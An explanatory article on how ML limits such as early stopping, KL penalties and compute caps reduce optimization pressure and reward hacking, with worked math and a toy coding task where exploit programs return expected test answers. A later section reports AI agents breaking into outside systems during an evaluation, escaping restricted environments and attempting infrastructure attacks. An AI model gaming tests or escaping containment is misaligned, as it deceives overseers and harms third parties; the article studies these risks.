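# De facto satisficing in machine learning: early stopping, reward thresholds, KL penalties and compute limits

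## Satisficing and how to tell a restraint from a delay

Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide when they lack the information or computing power to find the best option.

Developers hardly ever run a machine learning search to its end, even though it is set up to find the model that scores highest on a chosen objective. They stop training early, cap the reward, end a task at the first success, let a system plan only a few steps ahead, limit its computing per answer, and penalize a model for moving far from an earlier version of itself. Most of these limits exist to save money, keep training stable or make the model work better on new data. They also reduce optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process favours options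 that score higher on its objective. It is less clear how long the reduction lasts. A limit *restrains* if the outcome stays bounded no matter how much time, compute or ability anyone adds, and only *delays* if adding more would still produce the outcome the limit had prevented.

### Simon's house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people make complex choices the way economists then assumed, by working out the consequences of every alternative and taking the one with the highest payoff. His model instead starts with a very crude payoff of 1 if an outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. For example, someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price, a threshold psychologists call the aspiration level. Offers come in one after another, and the seller takes the first that reaches it.

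Simon defended a seller who treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though the second is better, because the seller may never see them side by side and may have to accept or refuse one before the next arrives. Settling for a good option can also save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen chess moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he looked for a "good" move instead of the "best" one in two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

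Aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so a searcher who keeps failing eventually finds something acceptable. Simon added that a more persistent searcher keeps the same standard and widens the range of options instead. In an appendix, he derived the optimal acceptance price for the house, which equals the sale price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and setting every later acceptance price optimally. To compute it, the seller needs the probability distribution of offers for every future day. Sellers without that information start high and adjust as offers come in.

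Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a paper that examined how simple a set of choice mechanisms could be and still reproduce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) traces the term to that paper, where Simon combined "satisfy" and "suffice" and illustrated the idea with a model of foraging.

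Satisficing is not necessarily modest, because a satisficer's aspirations can change. Simon allowed in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that a chooser whose aspirations adapt might, in the long run, make the same choices as an optimizer that accounts for the time and effort of searching. Such a chooser ends up demanding more if search gets easier and good options become more plentiful, so a satisficer's demands stay the same only if its standard is fixed.

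### By design and de facto

Reverdy and colleagues deliberately build satisficing into the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") whose average payoffs it does not know. The usual objective penalizes the agent for the gap between the average payoffs of the best arm and the arm it picked. Reverdy and colleagues instead set a threshold $\mathcal{M}$ and make the penalty $\max\{\mathcal{M}-m_i,\,0\}$, where $m_i$ is the average payoff of arm $i$, so there is no penalty for choosing an arm at or above the threshold. A second parameter sets how confident the agent must be that its arm meets the threshold. Under some of their objectives the agent tries its options a finite number of times, but under others it keeps exploring. The designer also has to choose $\mathcal{M}$ without knowing the best arm's average payoff, and if $\mathcal{M}$ is higher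 than that average, no arm can meet it. Reverdy and colleagues assume that the threshold is not set that high.

That is satisficing by design, and so is building an agent with a satisficing goal, as some researchers do. De facto satisficing happens by accident, when a limit adopted for cost or stability also stops optimization short. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe it using a standard result from learning theory, which splits the gap between a trained model and the ideal one into three errors. Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent the ideal solution, estimation error because the data are finite, and optimization error because the search halts before it reaches the best available parameters. They note that developers often leave optimization error in deliberately, for example by stopping training early.

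The likeness to Simon's seller is loose. A training run that ends after a fixed number of steps has no aspiration level. It stops because the budget has run out, and the result may be well above or well below what a person would call good enough. Maier and colleagues do not think developers of general-purpose AI should rely on such accidental limits. They argue that a principled limit is necessary because nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful. Their argument is conceptual, and they call it plausible that strong optimization goes badly wrong by default but do not measure this.

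In his lecture, Simon described two ways to satisfice. A decision-maker can find the optimum of a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Training against a score resembles the first method, because the score simplifies what people want. The optimum of the simplified world may be a poor choice in the real one.

### When the score and the aim come apart

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The proxy reward is the score that training actually optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that this score is meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as what happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.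 Their formal definition concerns the possibility of this. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the proxy reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average and $J_2(\pi)$ for the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, there is a step up on the proxy that is a step down in truth.

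Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but has a lower true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, there is no such conflict as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. The conflict returns if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, while a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both.

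Skalse and colleagues prove that, over any set of policies that contains some policy and every small change to it, two rewards can avoid hackability only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two linear functions that never conflict over such a set must rank its members identically unless one is constant.

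As a corollary, the result still holds if a designer considers only policies whose proxy reward lies within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, because that set has volume too. Satisficing by accepting a nearly optimal proxy score therefore gives no guarantee about the true reward. For finite sets of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, unless developers give up optimizing rewards altogether, they must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling optimization, for instance by limiting it.

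The definition is strict, as they admit. It counts a pair as hackable even if no training run would find the offending step, and hackability does not guarantee that hacking will occur. In 2022 experiments that they cite, Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

When reward hacking occurs, proxy and true reward often rise together at first, and then true reward falls while the proxy keeps climbing. The later stage is called overoptimization, and researchers have measured this pattern in language models. Limits are interesting for safety because a search that stops before true reward starts to fall keeps the earlier gains without the later loss.

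Two training methods supply most of the proxies for today's language models, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, set out both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training raises the score that the reward model gives. Training also charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

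$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check called a verifier replaces the reward model and passes or fails each output. Unit tests for code are a common verifier. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow, though people often assume they are safe from hacking, because a check on the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

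The second term in the formula is a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For example, the divergence of a coin that always lands heads from a fair coin is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If $P$ gives any weight to an output that $Q$ never produces, the divergence is infinite. A KL budget sets a hard cap on the divergence, while a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the reward.

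### A coding task with one exploit

The limits are easier to compare in an invented case with round numbers. A base model (the model before reinforcement learning) writes programs, and a set of tests checks them. An exploit is an output that scores well on the proxy but fails the intended task, such as a program that just returns the answers the tests expect. A graded score might also reward speed, and this kind of program can be very fast because it computes nothing.

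| Output | How often the base model writes it | Pass/fail score | Graded score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 20.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Failing program | 79.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The base model's average score is close to its true reward of 0.200 under both pass/fail scoring (0.201) and graded scoring (0.202). The optimal policy under graded scoring writes only exploits, which gives it a proxy score of 2 and a true reward of 0. Under pass/fail scoring, any mixture of correct programs and exploits gets the maximum score of 1, so the true reward at the optimum could be anything from 0 to 1. Both scores are hackable in the formal sense. Under pass/fail scoring, for instance, a policy that writes exploits 60% of the time and otherwise fails outscores one that writes correct programs half the time and otherwise fails.

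### Where a limit can sit

A developer could intervene in this task at several places. During training, the developer can stop the search early or add a KL penalty. Scoring the reward as pass/fail removes the extra point for the exploit. After training, the developer can limit how outputs are selected, for example by keeping n small in best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If the model works as an agent, acting over many steps, the developer can also limit how far ahead it plans and how much text it generates, and set when the task counts as over. The place of the limit affects who can lift it. Changing the reward requires a new training run, but anyone willing to pay for the computing can draw 1,000 samples instead of ten.

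### Four questions for any limit

The same four questions apply wherever a limit is placed. Does it bind in practice? Does the outcome stay bounded as time, compute or ability grows? Does the limit change the direction of training, or only how much training happens? Does anyone have a reason to loosen it?

A limit that never binds makes no difference to the outcome. A cap of a million tokens has no effect on an agent that finishes in ten thousand, and a KL penalty with a tiny $\beta$ may barely change the result of training. Finding out whether a limit matters requires comparing runs with and without it, or at least recording how often the system reaches it.

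A limit that restrains a system today may stop doing so when time, compute or ability grows. Stopping after 1,000 training steps limits the number of steps, but a better learning algorithm learns more in each one. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies and that better optimization often brings unexpected qualitative changes. Their example is a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah. Weaker searches had missed a cartwheeling gait that was still possible, and a stronger search found it. The gait so far exceeded earlier performance that it broke the simulator.

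It also matters whether a limit changes the direction of training or only the amount. Under graded scoring, halving the number of training steps leaves the exploit as the highest-scoring output, and the model just moves less far toward it. Pass/fail scoring gives the exploit and a correct program the same reward, so training no longer favors the exploit over the correct program. A limit on direction can hold up under much more optimization, but only if it covers the exploits that matter. Pass/fail scoring still rewards the exploit more than a failed program.

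Whether a limit lasts also depends on who gains from loosening it. A limit that exists to save computing loses its purpose as computing gets cheaper. Simon expected more powerful computers to change both the recommended methods of decision-making in firms and actual practice. Competition also creates pressure to loosen limits. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon calls natural selection a kind of satisficing, because survivors need only be fitter than the competitors they beat. This standard rises whenever the competitors improve. Developers have a selfish reason to keep early stopping, but only as long as their own tests show that further training would make the model worse.

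## Stopping training early

In its classical form, early stopping keeps a model from memorizing its training examples. The developer sets some data aside, trains on the rest, and regularly measures the model on the held-out data and saves a copy of its parameters, called a checkpoint. At first, error falls on both sets. Later the model begins to fit random quirks of the training examples, so its training error keeps falling while its held-out error rises. One bad measurement may be noise, so the developer usually waits for a few in a row before ending the run, then keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out result.

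### What stopping early leaves unlearned

Early stopping is a form of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely so that it does better on new data. Least-squares regression shows why this works, because a simple formula describes the whole course of its training.

Suppose a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error. Each step moves the weights downhill by the slope of the error times a step size $\eta$. The error surface is a bowl. Along each of its main directions it has a curvature $\lambda$, which is large where the inputs vary a lot and small where they hardly vary. If $w^*$ is the best-fitting weight along one of these directions, the slope at $w_t$ is $\lambda(w_t-w^*)$, and one step gives

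$$w_{t+1}-w^* = (1-\eta\lambda)(w_t-w^*).$$

Every step therefore shrinks the remaining distance by the same factor. For a model that starts with all weights at zero, the fitted share after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{w_t}{w^*} = 1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, a steep direction and a flat one progress at very different speeds:

| Steps | Fitted share at curvature 1 | Fitted share at curvature 0.01 |
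|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.997% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 99.995% |

The data also determine the weights least precisely along flat directions. Noise in the examples shifts the best-fitting weight with a variance inversely proportional to the curvature $\lambda$, so the variance is a hundred times larger at curvature 0.01 than at curvature 1. Training that stops after 100 steps moves the weights almost all the way to their best-fitting values along the steep direction, but less than a tenth of the way along the flat, noisy one.

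This protection is gone after 10,000 steps. Maier and colleagues point out that optimization error does not change the learning objective. The minimum therefore stays in the same place, and more training steps lead to it.

The formula also has no term for whether a direction is good or bad. If an exploit lay along the steep direction and the intended task along the flat one, a model stopped after 100 steps would have learned almost all of the exploit and less than a tenth of the task. Early stopping therefore protects only against exploits that the model learns more slowly than the task.

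The coding task from the previous section involves a race similar to the one in the least-squares problem. In a simplified training rule, each step multiplies the probability of every output by $e^{0.1\times\text{score}}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Under graded scoring, an exploit scores 2 and a correct program scores 1, so each step favors exploits over correct programs. But correct programs start far ahead, because the base model writes 200 of them for every exploit. The share of correct programs peaks at 78% after 33 steps. By step 100 it has fallen below 1%, while the proxy score has doubled from 0.99 at step 33 to 1.99.

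Stopping at step 33 would work very well here. It would work much worse if the base model wrote exploits 5% of the time and failing programs 75% of the time. The best stopping point would then be around step 14, where the true reward would peak at 34%. In both cases the developer also has to find the right step, and can't do so from the proxy score.

### Calculating when to stop

One option is to calculate a safe stopping point from how wrong the proxy could be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives and tests a rule for doing this. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target.

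They worked with small simulated worlds in which a computer can calculate the best policy. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and others were grids with a cliff along the bottom edge, where an agent next to the drop may slip. The rest had a tree structure or random transitions between as many as 512 states. In each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward and blended it with the other in different proportions. This produced ten proxies per run, ranging from close to the true reward to far from it.

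The researchers varied optimization pressure rather than varying training time directly. They computed policies that trade proxy reward against randomness, then reduced the weight on randomness, so that the agent acts at random at zero pressure and follows the best policy for the proxy at full pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as the pressure increased. This percentage depends on how the researchers sampled worlds and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often a proxy designed by a developer would fail. The result does show that overoptimization can occur in many kinds of simple worlds that nobody designed to produce it.

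The explanation is geometric. Like the hackability proof by Skalse and colleagues, it relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies define a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that solid. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two disagree.

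A policy that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid, for instance because it already never takes some action and so cannot take it less often. From there it can raise the proxy only by moving along the face, which may lower the true reward. Each new face it hits changes its direction again. The proxy also rises less per unit of distance as training goes on, which makes a harmful turn more likely late in training than early.

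The stopping rule uses that shrinking gain. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the developer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward, $\eta_i$ the vector of action frequencies of the $i$-th policy (not the step size from before), and $g$ the rate at which the proxy $J_1$ would rise if the policy could move straight along it. Training stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

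$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|} < g\,\sin\theta.$$

For a bound of 30 degrees, training stops when the next step would raise the proxy at less than half the straight-line rate. The threshold is 87% of that rate for a bound of 60 degrees and about 9% for 5 degrees. Below the threshold, the next step would reduce at least one possible true reward within the angle $\theta$, while above it the step would reduce none of them.

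This rule prevented the drop in true reward in every test, though numerical problems left 320 cases without a result. The success is unsurprising, because the theorem guarantees it whenever the bound on the angle is correct, and the researchers, having built both rewards, could calculate the angle. Developers of real systems do not have the true reward written down. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the developers' bound is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping. A bound that is too large is safe but stops training sooner than necessary. The researchers suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but trustworthy measure such as expert judgement.

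Even with the correct angle, the rule gave up on average about 10% of the true reward in the random worlds, 20% to 21% in the trees, 29% to 41% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the cliff grids. The rule is pessimistic by design, since it stops as soon as further training would lower even one possible true reward, even if it would raise nearly all the others. For the cases that did show a drop, the researchers fitted a line relating the size of the drop to the reward lost by stopping. According to that line, stopping gives a net benefit only when the drop it prevents is larger than about a fifth of the distance between the worst and best possible policies. Individual cases scattered widely around the line.

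With a sound bound, however, a developer would have a restraint in the strict sense, which a step limit is not. The stopping rule depends on the current policy and how much the proxy reward is still increasing, so a faster learning algorithm would reach the stopping point sooner but could not pass it. Both the bound and the calculation are difficult to obtain. Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the calculation because an exact version was already infeasible. For a language model, the vector of action frequencies would be astronomically long, because every possible preceding text counts as a separate state.

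### A second measure

The usual alternative is to keep training and watch for trouble, which requires a measure whose errors differ from those of the proxy. Holding out data is not enough if the same tests and timer grade it. In the coding task, exploits would also score 2 on a held-out set of 500 fresh problems, and the held-out curve would keep climbing. Fresh problems can reveal memorization but not faulty scoring. For pass/fail verifiers, there is a proof that the record of passes and failures cannot expose exploits. To see the peak at step 33, somebody has to read a sample of the programs or run tests that are not used in training.

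*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cloud platforms where many customers run RLHF jobs on shared processors. Such a platform can monitor the training loss, the reward model's score and the results of separate evaluations. When a run starts to exploit its reward model, the loss keeps falling and the reward keeps rising, so the job appears to deserve more computing. Only the separate evaluation gets worse. EvalStop ends an RLHF job after two consecutive declines in that evaluation, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

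Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop on a simulated workload of 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF, using five random seeds. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, quality peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declines, while in the rest it improves until the end. They calibrated the decline to measurements that Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2023. They compared EvalStop with stopping every RLHF job at a fixed point and with stopping when the training loss levels off.

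| Stopping rule | Hacking runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point (50% or 65% of the run) | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Two declines in a separate evaluation (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 1.5% |

Hacking runs made up 98.3% of the runs that EvalStop stopped. It also cut the computing used after a job's peak by about 22%, so a platform has a financial reason to use it. The fixed rule saved more computing but cut off most of the healthy runs, which suggests that setting a step limit without looking at quality is risky.

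All of these training curves are simulated. Zhang and colleagues designed the hacking runs so that quality would peak and then decline, and so that the separate evaluation would register the decline with modest noise. Their results show that a very simple rule can find a decline of this shape, but not how often real runs have that shape or whether the evaluations developers actually use would detect it. An exploit that fools both the reward model and the separate evaluation would never trigger the rule.

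The results also depend on how often the platform evaluates the model. EvalStop saved 24% of the planned compute with evaluations at every 5% of the run, but less than 1% with evaluations at every 30%. At the default interval of 15%, two declines cannot show up until at least 15% of the run has passed after the peak. Training therefore continues past the peak, and reverting to the saved checkpoint undoes the extra training.

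Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the separate evaluation is a small act of optimization, equivalent to best-of-n selection where n is the number of checkpoints. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the evaluation noise follows a normal distribution, the winner's score will on average overstate its quality by 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. This is a mild problem for one run, but a serious one if the developer adjusts the data, the reward model and the training settings over dozens of runs, always keeping what does best on the same evaluation. The evaluation then becomes a second proxy, and the developer needs another measure to check it.

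Keeping checkpoints partly answers the objection from Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate the harmful point in advance, because a developer who can recognize the peak after passing it doesn't need to predict it. But restoring an earlier checkpoint only reverses changes to the model, not anything an agent did to other people's computers during the run.

### Pauses that end

Often a run stops for reasons unrelated to a peak, such as the budget running out or the processors being needed elsewhere. If the checkpoint includes the internal state of the training algorithm, the developer can resume later from the same place. In the least-squares example, a run that pauses at step 100 and resumes for another 9,900 steps ends with exactly the same weights as an uninterrupted run of 10,000 steps. A pause makes a lasting difference only if something else changes before the restart.

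OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice in 2026 and has published some of the changes it made. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it trained on a smaller scale and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

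The second pause came in September and lasted 11 days, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until October 23. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. In some cases they succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before training resumed. In a separate review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that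 OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

Most of these changes concern containment and monitoring, which limit what a model can do during training without changing its objective. But in August OpenAI also reported that it was improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour, and training its most capable models to exploit weaknesses in rewards and graders less. Changes like these two alter the direction of training, so the resumed run may not end up where the old one was heading.

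Some evidence suggests that OpenAI can change this behaviour, but not that the pauses changed it. The company used the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards. Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, never did. OpenAI credits several long-running lines of work, including more careful grading during reinforcement learning. The improvement did not carry over reliably to the next model. OpenAI dropped its plan to release Astra's successor after it did worse in safety tests, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). By November 17 the company had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, according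 to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were by then debating whether to stop training still more advanced models, but neither company had announced a general halt.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) gives January as the new start date, which Amodei said could slip again if security work fell behind. Smaller-scale research continued, and he acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay.

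On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better, rather than until a set date. One measure he suggests is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says that new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, an extrapolated range, but he does not know what they would be. Exame points out that training after the pre-training stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. Reinforcement learning is this kind of training, so a limit on perplexity alone would not stop it.

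## What a KL penalty toward a reference policy bounds

A KL penalty changes the optimum that training moves toward, whereas pausing a run and resuming it later does not. A developer can work out which policy unlimited training would reach under the penalty.

### The reference policy, reweighted

Fix a prompt and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to output $y$. Written out, the KL-penalized objective is

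$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint and set the derivative for each output to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

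It follows that $\ln\pi(y)$ equals $\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every output. Exponentiating gives the optimum,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

This optimum is unique. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the objective as $\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where the first term does not depend on the policy and the second is zero only at $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point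 out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is flawless.

$Z$ cancels in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. *GARDO* (2025) gives this ratio as their ratio under the reference policy times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. In the coding task, the base model writes one exploit for every 200 correct programs, and graded scoring gives the exploit one more point than a correct program. At the optimum, there are therefore $e^{1/\beta}/200$ exploits per correct program.

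| β | Correct programs | Exploits | Failing programs | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 0.5% | 59.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 63.4% | 2.3% | 34.3% | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 10.9% | 11.1% | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 56.5% | 41.9% | 1.5% | 3.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 6.81 |

Exploits outnumber correct programs when β falls below $1/\ln 200$, or about 0.19. If the base model wrote exploits once in a million outputs instead of once in a thousand, this threshold would be about 0.08. So making the exploit a thousand times rarer lets the developer reduce β by a factor of only about 2.3.

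The simplified training rule from the previous section passes through the same policies. After $t$ steps it has multiplied each probability by $e^{0.1t\times\text{score}}$, so stopping at step $t$ is equivalent to setting β to $10/t$. Step 33 corresponds to a β of about 0.3, and the true reward peaks at 78% either way. But a run with β at 0.3 stays at that policy however long it lasts, while an unpenalized run goes on to find exploits. A fixed penalty therefore limits how far extra training or better search can move the policy, but it doesn't prevent a developer from lowering β or changing the reference policy.

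Real training only approximates this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula applies to both RLHF and RLVR, but that the algorithms used in practice optimize substitutes for the exact objective.

### Average reward and rare acts

A KL budget of $K$ nats limits how much the average reward can rise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for rewards that follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It starts from a general inequality for any function $f$ of the output:

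$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{f}].$$

Setting $f=t(r-\mu)$ for some positive $t$ makes the last term $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so the gain in average reward is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Two nats of KL divergence can therefore raise the average reward by at most two standard deviations, and eight nats by at most four. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the square root to how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference policy, that is, to the tails of the reward distribution. The limit holds whenever these tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, which is true of every bounded reward if $\sigma$ is set large enough.

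The inequality also works for the true reward and with the sign reversed, so a KL budget limits how far the average true reward can fall. But it gives weak protection against an act that is rare and serious. Suppose the reference policy commits some act with probability $p$ and a developer wants to know what it costs to raise this to $q$. The cheapest way is to scale up all outputs that contain the act by one factor and scale down all the others by another, which costs

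$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For a one-in-a-million act and $q=0.41$, the first term is $0.41\times\ln 410{,}000$, or 5.30, and the second is $0.59\times\ln 0.59$, or −0.31, for a total of 4.99. A budget of five nats is therefore enough for the model to do a one-in-a-million act 41% of the time. One nat is enough for 9.5%, and 13.8 nats are enough for certainty. Keeping the act's probability below one in a thousand would require a budget under 0.006 nats.

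Developers usually measure divergence as an average over prompts, which weakens the protection further. A policy that diverges by 13.8 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest has an average divergence of only 0.14 nats. Training produces the large divergence on those few prompts only if the resulting behavior earns reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root limit fails if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a reward above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL budget then places no limit on the average reward. For any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, there are distributions with arbitrarily high means and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

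To prove this, they pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of rewards above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of these rewards is worth more than $t$, so together they add roughly $c$ or more to the average. The cost in nats is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{P(r>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and let $c$ be 10. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy must raise the chance of exceeding it from one in a billion to 1%, which takes 0.15 nats. At a threshold of a million, only one output in 100,000 has to exceed it, which takes 0.0003 nats. The divergence would level off near $c$ under an exponential tail and keep growing under a normal one.

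Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If only the error has a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying extremely close to the reference policy and doing no better than it on the true reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics. Kwa and colleagues think a bad result is likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can trade the quality of its other outputs for more extreme exploits.

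Light tails can lead to the opposite conclusion. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. The weight $e^{(\text{true}+\text{error})/\beta}$ is a product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so when the two are independent, the reweighting favours good outputs as strongly as it would with no error. Independence is a strong assumption, and the coding task violates it. The graded score is wrong by 2 points for exploits and correct for other outputs, so large errors occur only where the true reward is zero.

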